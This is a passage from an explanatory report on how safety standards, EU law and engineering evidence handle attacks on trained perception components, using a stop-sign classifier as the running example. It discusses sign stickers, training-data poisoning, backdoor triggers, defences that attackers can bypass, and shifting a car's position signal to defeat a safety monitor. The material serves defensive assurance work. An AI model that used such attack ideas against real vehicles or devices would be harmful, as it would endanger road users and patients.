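| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Attacks on vehicle systems | No | Yes, if the weakness counts as a vulnerability |
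| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Errors and insufficiencies of AI elements | Yes, after another standard has identified the hazard | The weakness, with the same condition |
| UL 4600 | The safety argument for autonomous vehicles | Yes | Yes |

The attack may therefore not be covered at all, even though the classifier's weakness is covered twice. A safety team using ISO 21448 could test the classifier on defaced signs, write "deliberate alteration: see TARA" in its worksheet and analyse the attack no further. The security team might not have listed road signs among the things it needs to protect, because the signs belong to the highway authority. Each team would have followed a defensible reading of its own standard.

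Safety and security analyses can similarly both miss deliberate mislabelling by a bribed labeller. The dataset analysis under ISO/PAS 8800 covers images that are wrong, missing or unrepresentative, but the hazard analysis it relies on comes from standards written for faults and insufficiencies rather than attacks. A TARA would cover deliberate mislabelling only if the security team counted the training data as an asset.

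A carmaker can close both gaps without waiting for new standards. It could list "objects in the sensors' field of view" and "training data and labels" in the system description that both teams start from, and assign a particular person to analyze the attacks on each.

ISO might also settle the question, because it has marked ISO 21448 for revision. For now, the standards are voluntary in most places, although regulators and courts may treat them as a measure of good practice. Czekster distinguishes them from two binding United Nations regulations of 2021, R155 on vehicle cybersecurity and R156 on software updates.

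### Outside the car industry

IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard from which ISO 26262 developed, has a broader starting point. Its 2010 edition requires the hazard analysis to consider malevolent or unauthorised action as well as faults and foreseeable misuse, and recommends a security threat analysis if such action is reasonably foreseeable. A factory that uses a trained camera system to stop a press when a hand comes near would therefore have to consider whether someone might deceive the camera. Given the many published experiments with adversarial patches, it would be hard to argue that such deception is unforeseeable.

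IEC 61508 predates the widespread use of neural networks, and engineers have had trouble applying it to components that nobody can fully specify. ISO and IEC addressed this in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that applies to any industry. According to ISO, the report classifies uses of AI by the task the system performs, and the technology by how far existing standards can show that it is safe enough. For the easiest class of technology, an existing standard such as ISO 26262 is sufficient.

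These classes help a team judge how hard it will be to show that a component is safe, but they don't depend on who can reach its inputs. A network would be in the same class in a locked laboratory as at a public junction. A technical report also sets no requirements, but ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which can include them because it is a technical specification.

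The attacks that aviation's security rules address are called "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction". The term means human action that could affect an aircraft through unauthorised access to its information or system interfaces, or through their misuse, disruption or alteration. It includes malware and forged data but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic disturbance.

Suppose a delivery drone uses a camera to find a painted landing marker, and someone repaints the marker so that the drone descends over a footpath. The false information reaches the drone as ordinary light, and nobody has accessed its interfaces. This is hard to call an electronic interaction, so the drone's designers would have to include the altered marker in their safety analysis. The road sign example has much the same gap, but the aviation definition makes it easier to see.

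The Latvian CAA's *Civil aviation personnel* lists a separate European rule for aviation organisations, Regulation 2023/203, which requires them to manage information-security risks that could affect aviation safety. That regulation would give a maintenance firm that trained a network to spot cracks a good reason to protect its training images, even if the network was never used on board an aircraft.

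The US Food and Drug Administration published nonbinding draft guidance on AI-enabled medical device software in January 2025. It lists data poisoning and evasion among the threats that manufacturers should address in their applications. It also lists bias and performance drift, which can happen by accident but could also be caused by an attacker. This is close to a joint analysis, because a manufacturer following the guidance has to consider both explanations for the same fault.

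### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is unusual because it names these attacks in law. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

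The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are working out what this means in practice in a draft standard, *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282). The draft has separate measures for each type of attack and calls for tests of resistance to poisoning and for adversarial tests that state what the attacker knows. CEN-CENELEC submitted it for public enquiry in May 2026 and forecast publication for 12 January 2027. Following the finished standard won't give a manufacturer the legal presumption that it has met the Act's requirements until the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal.

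The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, which describes a faint change to an image better than a large sticker. Its broader definition of model evasion includes the sticker, because it covers any attack that changes correct behaviour on particular inputs. The labeller is harder to classify, because Article 15(5) is about unauthorised third parties and the carmaker's contractor authorised the labeller to edit the labels. The article can sensibly be read to cover the labeller anyway, since nobody authorised the false labels, but the wording is open to dispute.

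CEN-CENELEC define risk in terms of probability, but they allow people to determine that probability subjectively and describe it in words. Nobody has a number for it, so a manufacturer could probably use a reasoned judgement instead. CEN-CENELEC also state that the measures can't guarantee protection against every attack.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. These dates don't depend on when the standards are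 ready.

The Act treats cars differently. Of the products in Annex I, the full high-risk rules apply directly only to those in Section A, and motor vehicles are in Section B, along with aircraft. For Section B products, the Act amends the sector's own laws to require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain new rules. The Act's title, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), names four vehicle regulations amended in this way, two of which cover cars. Article 15(5) therefore doesn't apply directly to a carmaker's sign classifier.

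The Omnibus also moved machinery to Section B. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements to the machinery regulation that reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 15. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028.

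| Product with a trained component | How Article 15(5) reaches it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component of a traffic control system | Directly, as critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical device that needs independent assessment | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Factory robot with an AI safety component | Through new requirements in machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| Car | Through future vehicle rules | No date fixed |
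| Aircraft | Through future aviation rules | No date fixed |

From January 2027, the machinery regulation will require control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the circumstances and risks, reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could lead to a hazardous situation. This requirement is based on the hazard and applies even if the attacker doesn't break into anything. It would cover an altered floor marking that sends a warehouse robot towards a person better than most of the car standards would.

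According to Legal 500, a high-risk system placed on the market before the relevant date comes under the AI Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and authorities will assess this by type and model. A manufacturer could launch an insulin-dosing app in July 2028 and keep selling the same model for years without meeting Article 15(5). Retraining the app's network might count as a significant change, which would give the manufacturer a reason to delay an update that could make the app safer.

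## Showing that an attack-caused hazard is controlled

A manufacturer that has found an attack and chosen a defence still has to persuade an assessor, a regulator or a court that the defence works. It normally does this with a safety case, which *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) defines as a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application and context. Engineers start from a broad claim, such as "the car stops at every stop sign", and divide it into smaller claims until a test or an analysis can support each one. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) lists the other elements as the strategy (how the engineers divided a claim), the context in which the claim holds, and the assumptions behind it. It adds that the automotive standard ISO/SAE 21434 requires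 such arguments for cybersecurity.

Engineers can't rule out every attack that could make the car miss a stop sign, because they would need evidence about attacks nobody has invented yet. They can support narrower claims by attacking the classifier themselves, proving that certain changes to its input can't affect its output, adding a backup that doesn't depend on it, and checking its training data.

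### Adversarial training and testing

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for attacks by attacking it while it learns. For each training image, the developers search for the small change that increases the loss most, and then train the classifier on the changed image. If θ stands for the classifier's parameters and the other symbols mean what they did before, the training looks for

min over θ of E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where the maximum covers all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

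In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 classifiers trained this way with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the most robust classifier labelled 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28% when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The best ordinary classifier labelled 99.5% of the unaltered images correctly, so the robust one made about 13 times as many errors on them. Some of that gap comes from different network designs, but the 41 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel could compare with an ordinary network of the same design were still less accurate on unaltered images, by an average of 7.9 percentage points.

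For a carmaker, these extra errors are accidental causes of the same hazard. If the ordinary classifier gets every attacked image wrong and all errors count equally, adversarial training reduces the total number of errors only when attackers have altered more than about 7% of the images. The share on real roads is surely far smaller, so the carmaker would need another reason to use adversarial training, such as an attacker's ability to pick the most dangerous junctions.

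The changes in these experiments are also too faint to represent a sticker. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences against visible patches that hide people from a detector. They scored the detectors by average precision, from 0 to 100. Without a defence, the detectors averaged 30.7 on the patched images. With NutNet, the best defence overall, they averaged 76.5, though the score fell to 55.8 in the worst case. Another defence, PAD, averaged 76.1 but took about 30 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres.

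Zheng and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of each defence. PAD held up fairly well, but other defences did not, and SAC was easy to bypass. The researchers also photographed 30 printed patches at different distances, angles and light levels. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight ahead, which is roughly how an approaching car sees a road sign.

A score from any of these tests is an upper limit on robustness, because a better attack can only lower it.

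### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the classifier's answer. Let g be the classifier together with its defence, and let A(x) be the set of all images that differ from image x only inside one square of p by p pixels. The guarantee for a certified image with the correct label y is

g(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x).

PatchCleanser, a 2022 defence against adversarial patches, covers parts of the image with black squares called masks. The masks are large enough, and close enough together, that at least one will completely hide the patch wherever the attacker puts it. The defence certifies an image if the classifier gives the right label under every mask and every pair of masks.

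This works because a certified image with an added patch is identical to the clean image when the same mask hides the patch in both. The classifier then gives the right label, and keeps giving it whichever second mask the defence adds. If a different first mask leaves the patch visible and produces a wrong label, adding the mask that hides the patch restores the right label. The wrong label therefore fails the check with second masks, which tells the defence which label to return.

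Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that the method almost never certified traffic signs, because a mask over the middle of a sign hides the digits or symbol that identifies it. With one small network, it certified none of 651 speed-limit images. They then trained the classifiers on images with the same masks over them. These are the results for their larger network on 2,000 images, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image:

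| Measure | Ordinary training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images right, no defence | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Clean images right, with defence | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Images certified | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| Patched images right, no defence | 76.6% | 80.7% |
| Patched images right, with defence | 74.6% | 85.7% |

The attack in the last two rows targeted the classifier without its defence. An attacker who planned for the defence might succeed more often, so accuracy against the worst possible patch lies between 60.0% and 85.7%. The defence also reduces accuracy on clean signs. An undefended, normally trained network misclassifies 0.8% of them, while the defended network with the most certificates misclassifies 6.3%.

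The proof doesn't depend on why the classifier is vulnerable, so it also covers a backdoor trigger that fits inside the square. If a stop sign 75 centimetres wide fills the image, the square is about 12 centimetres wide. A Post-it note would fit inside, but the guarantee doesn't cover two notes on opposite edges, a bag over the sign, a repainted face or light projected across the whole sign. Glare from a shiny sticker could also change pixels outside the square. Saxena and colleagues tested only digital patches and left physical stickers to future work.

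Certificates that cover only limited changes to each pixel value also leave out other ways an image can change. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that moving or rotating an image can fool leading models, and that shifting its hue and saturation can cut a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. A sign's appearance changes in similar ways when it fades or is twisted on its post.

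Most patch certificates also apply to clean test images, but an image from a car's camera may already contain a patch. A masking defence could certify each new image by checking that its label stays the same under every mask. If a patch has changed the label, however, the mask that hides the patch changes it back, so the defence can't certify the image. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with combinations of up to four masks. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, it reports 35.1% certified accuracy on images with a 16-pixel patch, while the leading earlier method failed completely. A planner could slow the car whenever a certificate is missing, but at this rate it would do so far too often.

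### A monitor and a simpler controller

An engineer can also accept that attackers may fool the classifier, and limit the consequences. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a design with a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The switching rule has to suit the particular machine. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safe controller doesn't need the same abilities as the high-performance one.

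At the stop sign, the safe controller could be a short program that uses only the car's speed, its position and a map of stop signs. The monitor switches control to it if the car is 30 metres from a mapped sign and the planner hasn't started to brake. Stopping from there at 50 km/h requires a deceleration of about 3.2 metres per second squared, only slightly harder than gentle braking.

*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) tested a related idea on simulated artificial pancreas systems, which measure a patient's blood glucose and deliver insulin automatically. Its safety engine predicts the patient's glucose level and, if the level is about to become dangerous, replaces the controller's dose with its own. The engine prevented 92.8% of hazards from faults and attacks, compared with 50.9% for fixed rules alone and 52.7% for a method based only on data. It also kept treatment going,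 unlike earlier designs that shut down the pump.

That result assumes that nobody can tamper with the safety engine and that the glucose readings it receives are genuine. The attack described earlier, in which someone alters the readings through a patient's Wi-Fi network, would violate the second assumption if the altered readings also reached the engine.

An attacker who knows about a monitor will try to stop it from triggering or to trigger it falsely. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which studies radio networks, notes that existing guarantees for these designs assume the monitor's errors are zero or random. If an attacker controls the monitor's inputs, the paper treats its failure as a "discontinuity" rather than a rate.

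Suppose the car's estimate of its position has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the monitor acts 3 metres early to allow for this, the error will exceed the allowance about once in 740 approaches. An attacker who can shift the position estimate by 10 metres will make the monitor act too late on almost every approach. The attacker could also shift the estimate the other way to make the car brake early, perhaps on a stretch of road where following drivers don't expect it.

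### Data provenance and backdoor screening

A monitor limits the damage from a poisoned classifier, while provenance records help to keep poisoned data out of the training set. The records show where each training image came from, who labelled it and who changed it later. Digital signatures can reveal changes made after signing, but an authorised labeller can still sign a false label. The records are therefore more useful for tracing errors to people than for preventing them.

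Suppose 1,000 labellers each handle 10,000 images, and 1% of honest labels are wrong. One bribed labeller falsifies another 250. A second firm relabels a random 2% of the images, or 200 from each person. This produces about 2,000 disagreements in total, of which about five come from the bribe. Without provenance records, no one could pick out those five.

With the records, the carmaker can count disagreements per labeller. An honest labeller should have about two and the bribed one about seven. If the carmaker investigates everyone with seven or more, it will investigate about five honest people and catch the bribed labeller just over half the time. Relabelling 5% of the images and setting the threshold at 13 would raise the chance of catching the bribed labeller to about 88%, with only about two honest people under suspicion. (The numbers are illustrative.)

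This check would miss poisoned images whose labels are correct, such as images that teach a car to accelerate when it sees a red patch. The carmaker needs backdoor screening to find these. Detection rates vary so much between attacks that a safety case has to name the attack each rate was measured on. A carmaker could measure its own rate by adding harmless images with known triggers to a copy of the dataset. A high rate would be evidence that the screening catches those triggers and similar ones.

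### Searching for faults and attacks together

An attack that fails on a dry day with a clean lens may succeed when the lens is dirty. Testers can't try every combination of attack and conditions by hand, but a program can search for the dangerous ones in a simulator. One method is adaptive stress testing, which *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes as looking for a failure while trying to maximise its probability.

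Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, used it on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The search program controls how the pedestrians move and how much noise is in the car's sensors. It learns from many runs, with these rewards:

- 0 if there is a collision
- −log(1 + M) for each earlier step, where M measures how far the chosen movement and noise are from what a model of the surroundings expects
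- −10,000 − 1,000 × the distance between car and pedestrian if the run ends without a collision

The program therefore searches for a collision that needs as few unusual events as possible. It found several in which the car hit a pedestrian because the simple driving model ignored anyone who hadn't yet stepped into the road. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), findings from such searches contributed to the certification case for ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

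The car version's reward only approximates probability, so the search can rank failures in the wrong order. The reward drops by 2.4 points for one error of 10 standard deviations, but by 6.9 points for ten errors of one standard deviation each. The search would therefore rank the extreme error higher, even though it is far less likely under a normal distribution. An analyst should recalculate the probabilities of the failures that the search finds.

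*AST-SafeSec* (2023) extends the method to attacks. It adds an attack to the random sensor errors of a simulated autonomous vehicle and searches for the most likely path to an incident, starting from normal states or from states in which something has failed. In the stop-sign example, the search might find that a sticker too weak to hide the sign by itself hides it when the camera also faces a low sun. A security test in good light and a safety test with an unaltered sign would both miss this combination.

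The most likely path to a hazard is hard to define when part of the path is an attack, because the attacker's choices have no natural probability. One solution is to let the search program choose any attack within the threat model without lowering the path's probability, so that only accidental faults lower it. The analyst then has to decide which faults are accidental. An attacker can't arrange for a dirty lens but can wait for a low sun, so the sun's position shouldn't lower the probability either.

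In red teaming, people do a similar task, attacking the system as a real opponent would and choosing their own methods. A search program can try thousands of combinations overnight and record exactly how each failure happened, but it can use only what the simulator contains. If the simulator cannot place a real stop sign beside a fast road, the program will never find that attack. A red team might find it, just as the attackers in the drone exercise thought of draining a battery. However, people try far fewer variations, and another team may not repeat their work exactly. The two methods work well together because engineers can add the red team's attacks to the simulator and search for the conditions in which they succeed.

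### Failure-free miles and failed attacks

If a test fleet drives n miles without a dangerous failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n per mile, with 95% confidence, as long as the cars keep meeting conditions like those in the test.

There is no such formula for attacks that testers failed to find, because the next attacker won't choose at random from the attacks the testers tried. In *Dynamic Deception*, a single pedestrian in a patterned shirt never stopped the simulated car in 10 runs. Treated as reliability evidence, those runs support a success rate below 26% for that attack, with 95% confidence. When two pedestrians coordinated their movements, the car stopped in up to half the runs. The 26% limit was still valid for one pedestrian, but it didn't apply to two.

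A new town or sign design also takes the car outside the tested conditions and should prompt new tests. But only an attacker would read the test report and choose something the carmaker hasn't tried.

Failed attacks are useful evidence if the testers record their effort. Suppose several experts spent a month on a sticker attack, with confidential design information, specialised equipment and easy access to signs, and found nothing that worked. On the attack-potential scale, an attack needing the same resources falls in the "low" feasibility class. The team's failure gives the analyst some reason to rate this attack no higher than low. It gives little reason to rate attacks the team never tried the same way, and the rating would change as soon as someone published a working pattern.

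### Conditions and expiry dates

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) points out that the claims and evidence in a safety case are valid in a specific context. For an attack, that context has to include the threat model. The claim "The classifier is robust to stickers" is too broad to defend. A better claim specifies the classifier version, the size and number of stickers, what the attacker knows, what the attacker can't change, and a deadline for reviewing the claim.

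Evidence from attack tests needs an expiry date because attacks improve while the car stays the same. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), researchers retested more than 50 defended models with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack and found that the original papers had often overstated robustness by more than 10 percentage points. A later attack did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. Nobody can calculate how long a result will remain valid, so any limit, such as six months, is a judgement. The main benefit of a limit is that somebody has to review the evidence again even if nothing has gone wrong.

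Some events should end a claim's validity before its expiry date, such as a newly published attack technique or an incident with another manufacturer's car. A named person should watch for them in research papers, incident reports and catalogues such as ATLAS. Software can do part of this work. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a tool for combined safety and security analysis, built into a quadcopter's feedback loop so that it could run during operation. But the tool depended on public vulnerability databases, which may never list a new sticker pattern.

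Retraining also invalidates test results and certificates, because they apply to one set of parameters. *E-LENS* (2025) notes that developers need to keep updating an assurance case as the data and the model's performance change. Recomputing certificates is fairly quick. For all 12,630 test images in the traffic-sign collection, with 666 masked versions of each, it takes 8.4 million classifier runs, or a little over two hours at an assumed 1,000 runs a second. Repeating the physical tests takes much longer.

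The team also has to renew the hazard analysis after retraining, but it can usually keep the same losses and hazards. The analyst should check whether new data came from a source that someone could poison, whether the classifier now produces any output the planner wasn't designed to handle, and whether fixing one weakness has made another more attractive to an attacker.

### A safety-case fragment for the stop sign

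Here is part of a safety case for the car with a map and a monitor. All the details are illustrative:

| Element | Content | Renew when |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | On surveyed routes, at up to 50 km/h, the car stops at a stop sign that an attacker within the threat model has altered | Anything below changes |
| Context | Planner version 3, monitor version 2, September map | Any of these changes |
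| Assumption (threat model) | The attacker can cover, repaint or put stickers on the sign, but can't alter the map, the position signal or the car's software | A new technique appears, or after six months |
| Strategy | Assume that the classifier always misses the sign, and show that the monitor stops the car | The monitor's role changes |
| Claim about the map | The map shows every stop sign on the route. Evidence: a survey of each junction | After 90 days, or after roadworks |
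| Claim about the monitor | The monitor stops the car if the planner doesn't. Evidence: 300 test-track approaches with sign reports switched off and no missed stops | The brakes, tyres or monitor change |
| Side claim | The map and monitor don't use the classifier, its training images or its labelling firm. Evidence: provenance records | A supplier changes |

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* includes side claims, each of which helps justify a step in the reasoning. Here the side claim rules out a map built with the same poisoned classifier.

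With this strategy, the carmaker doesn't have to prove that the classifier can resist every sticker. It can also use ordinary reliability statistics again, because within this threat model the attacker can't affect the remaining parts. The 300 successful approaches support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 1% for the monitor. That may not be low enough, because if 500 cars pass an altered sign every day, a 1% rate would mean five missed stops a day. Supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 successful approaches. The carmaker could run many of them in a simulator if it first showed that the simulated brakes and position errors match the real ones.

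The fragment covers only missed stops. An outdated map could make the monitor brake for a sign that the highway authority has removed, so the carmaker needs a separate claim about braking when another vehicle is close behind.

Suppose someone publishes a cheap way to shift a car's position signal by 10 metres. The assumption about the attacker is then false and the main claim no longer holds, even though the survey, the track results and the provenance records are still accurate. The carmaker could require drivers to confirm each stop themselves until it has a monitor that can check the car's position without relying on that signal.
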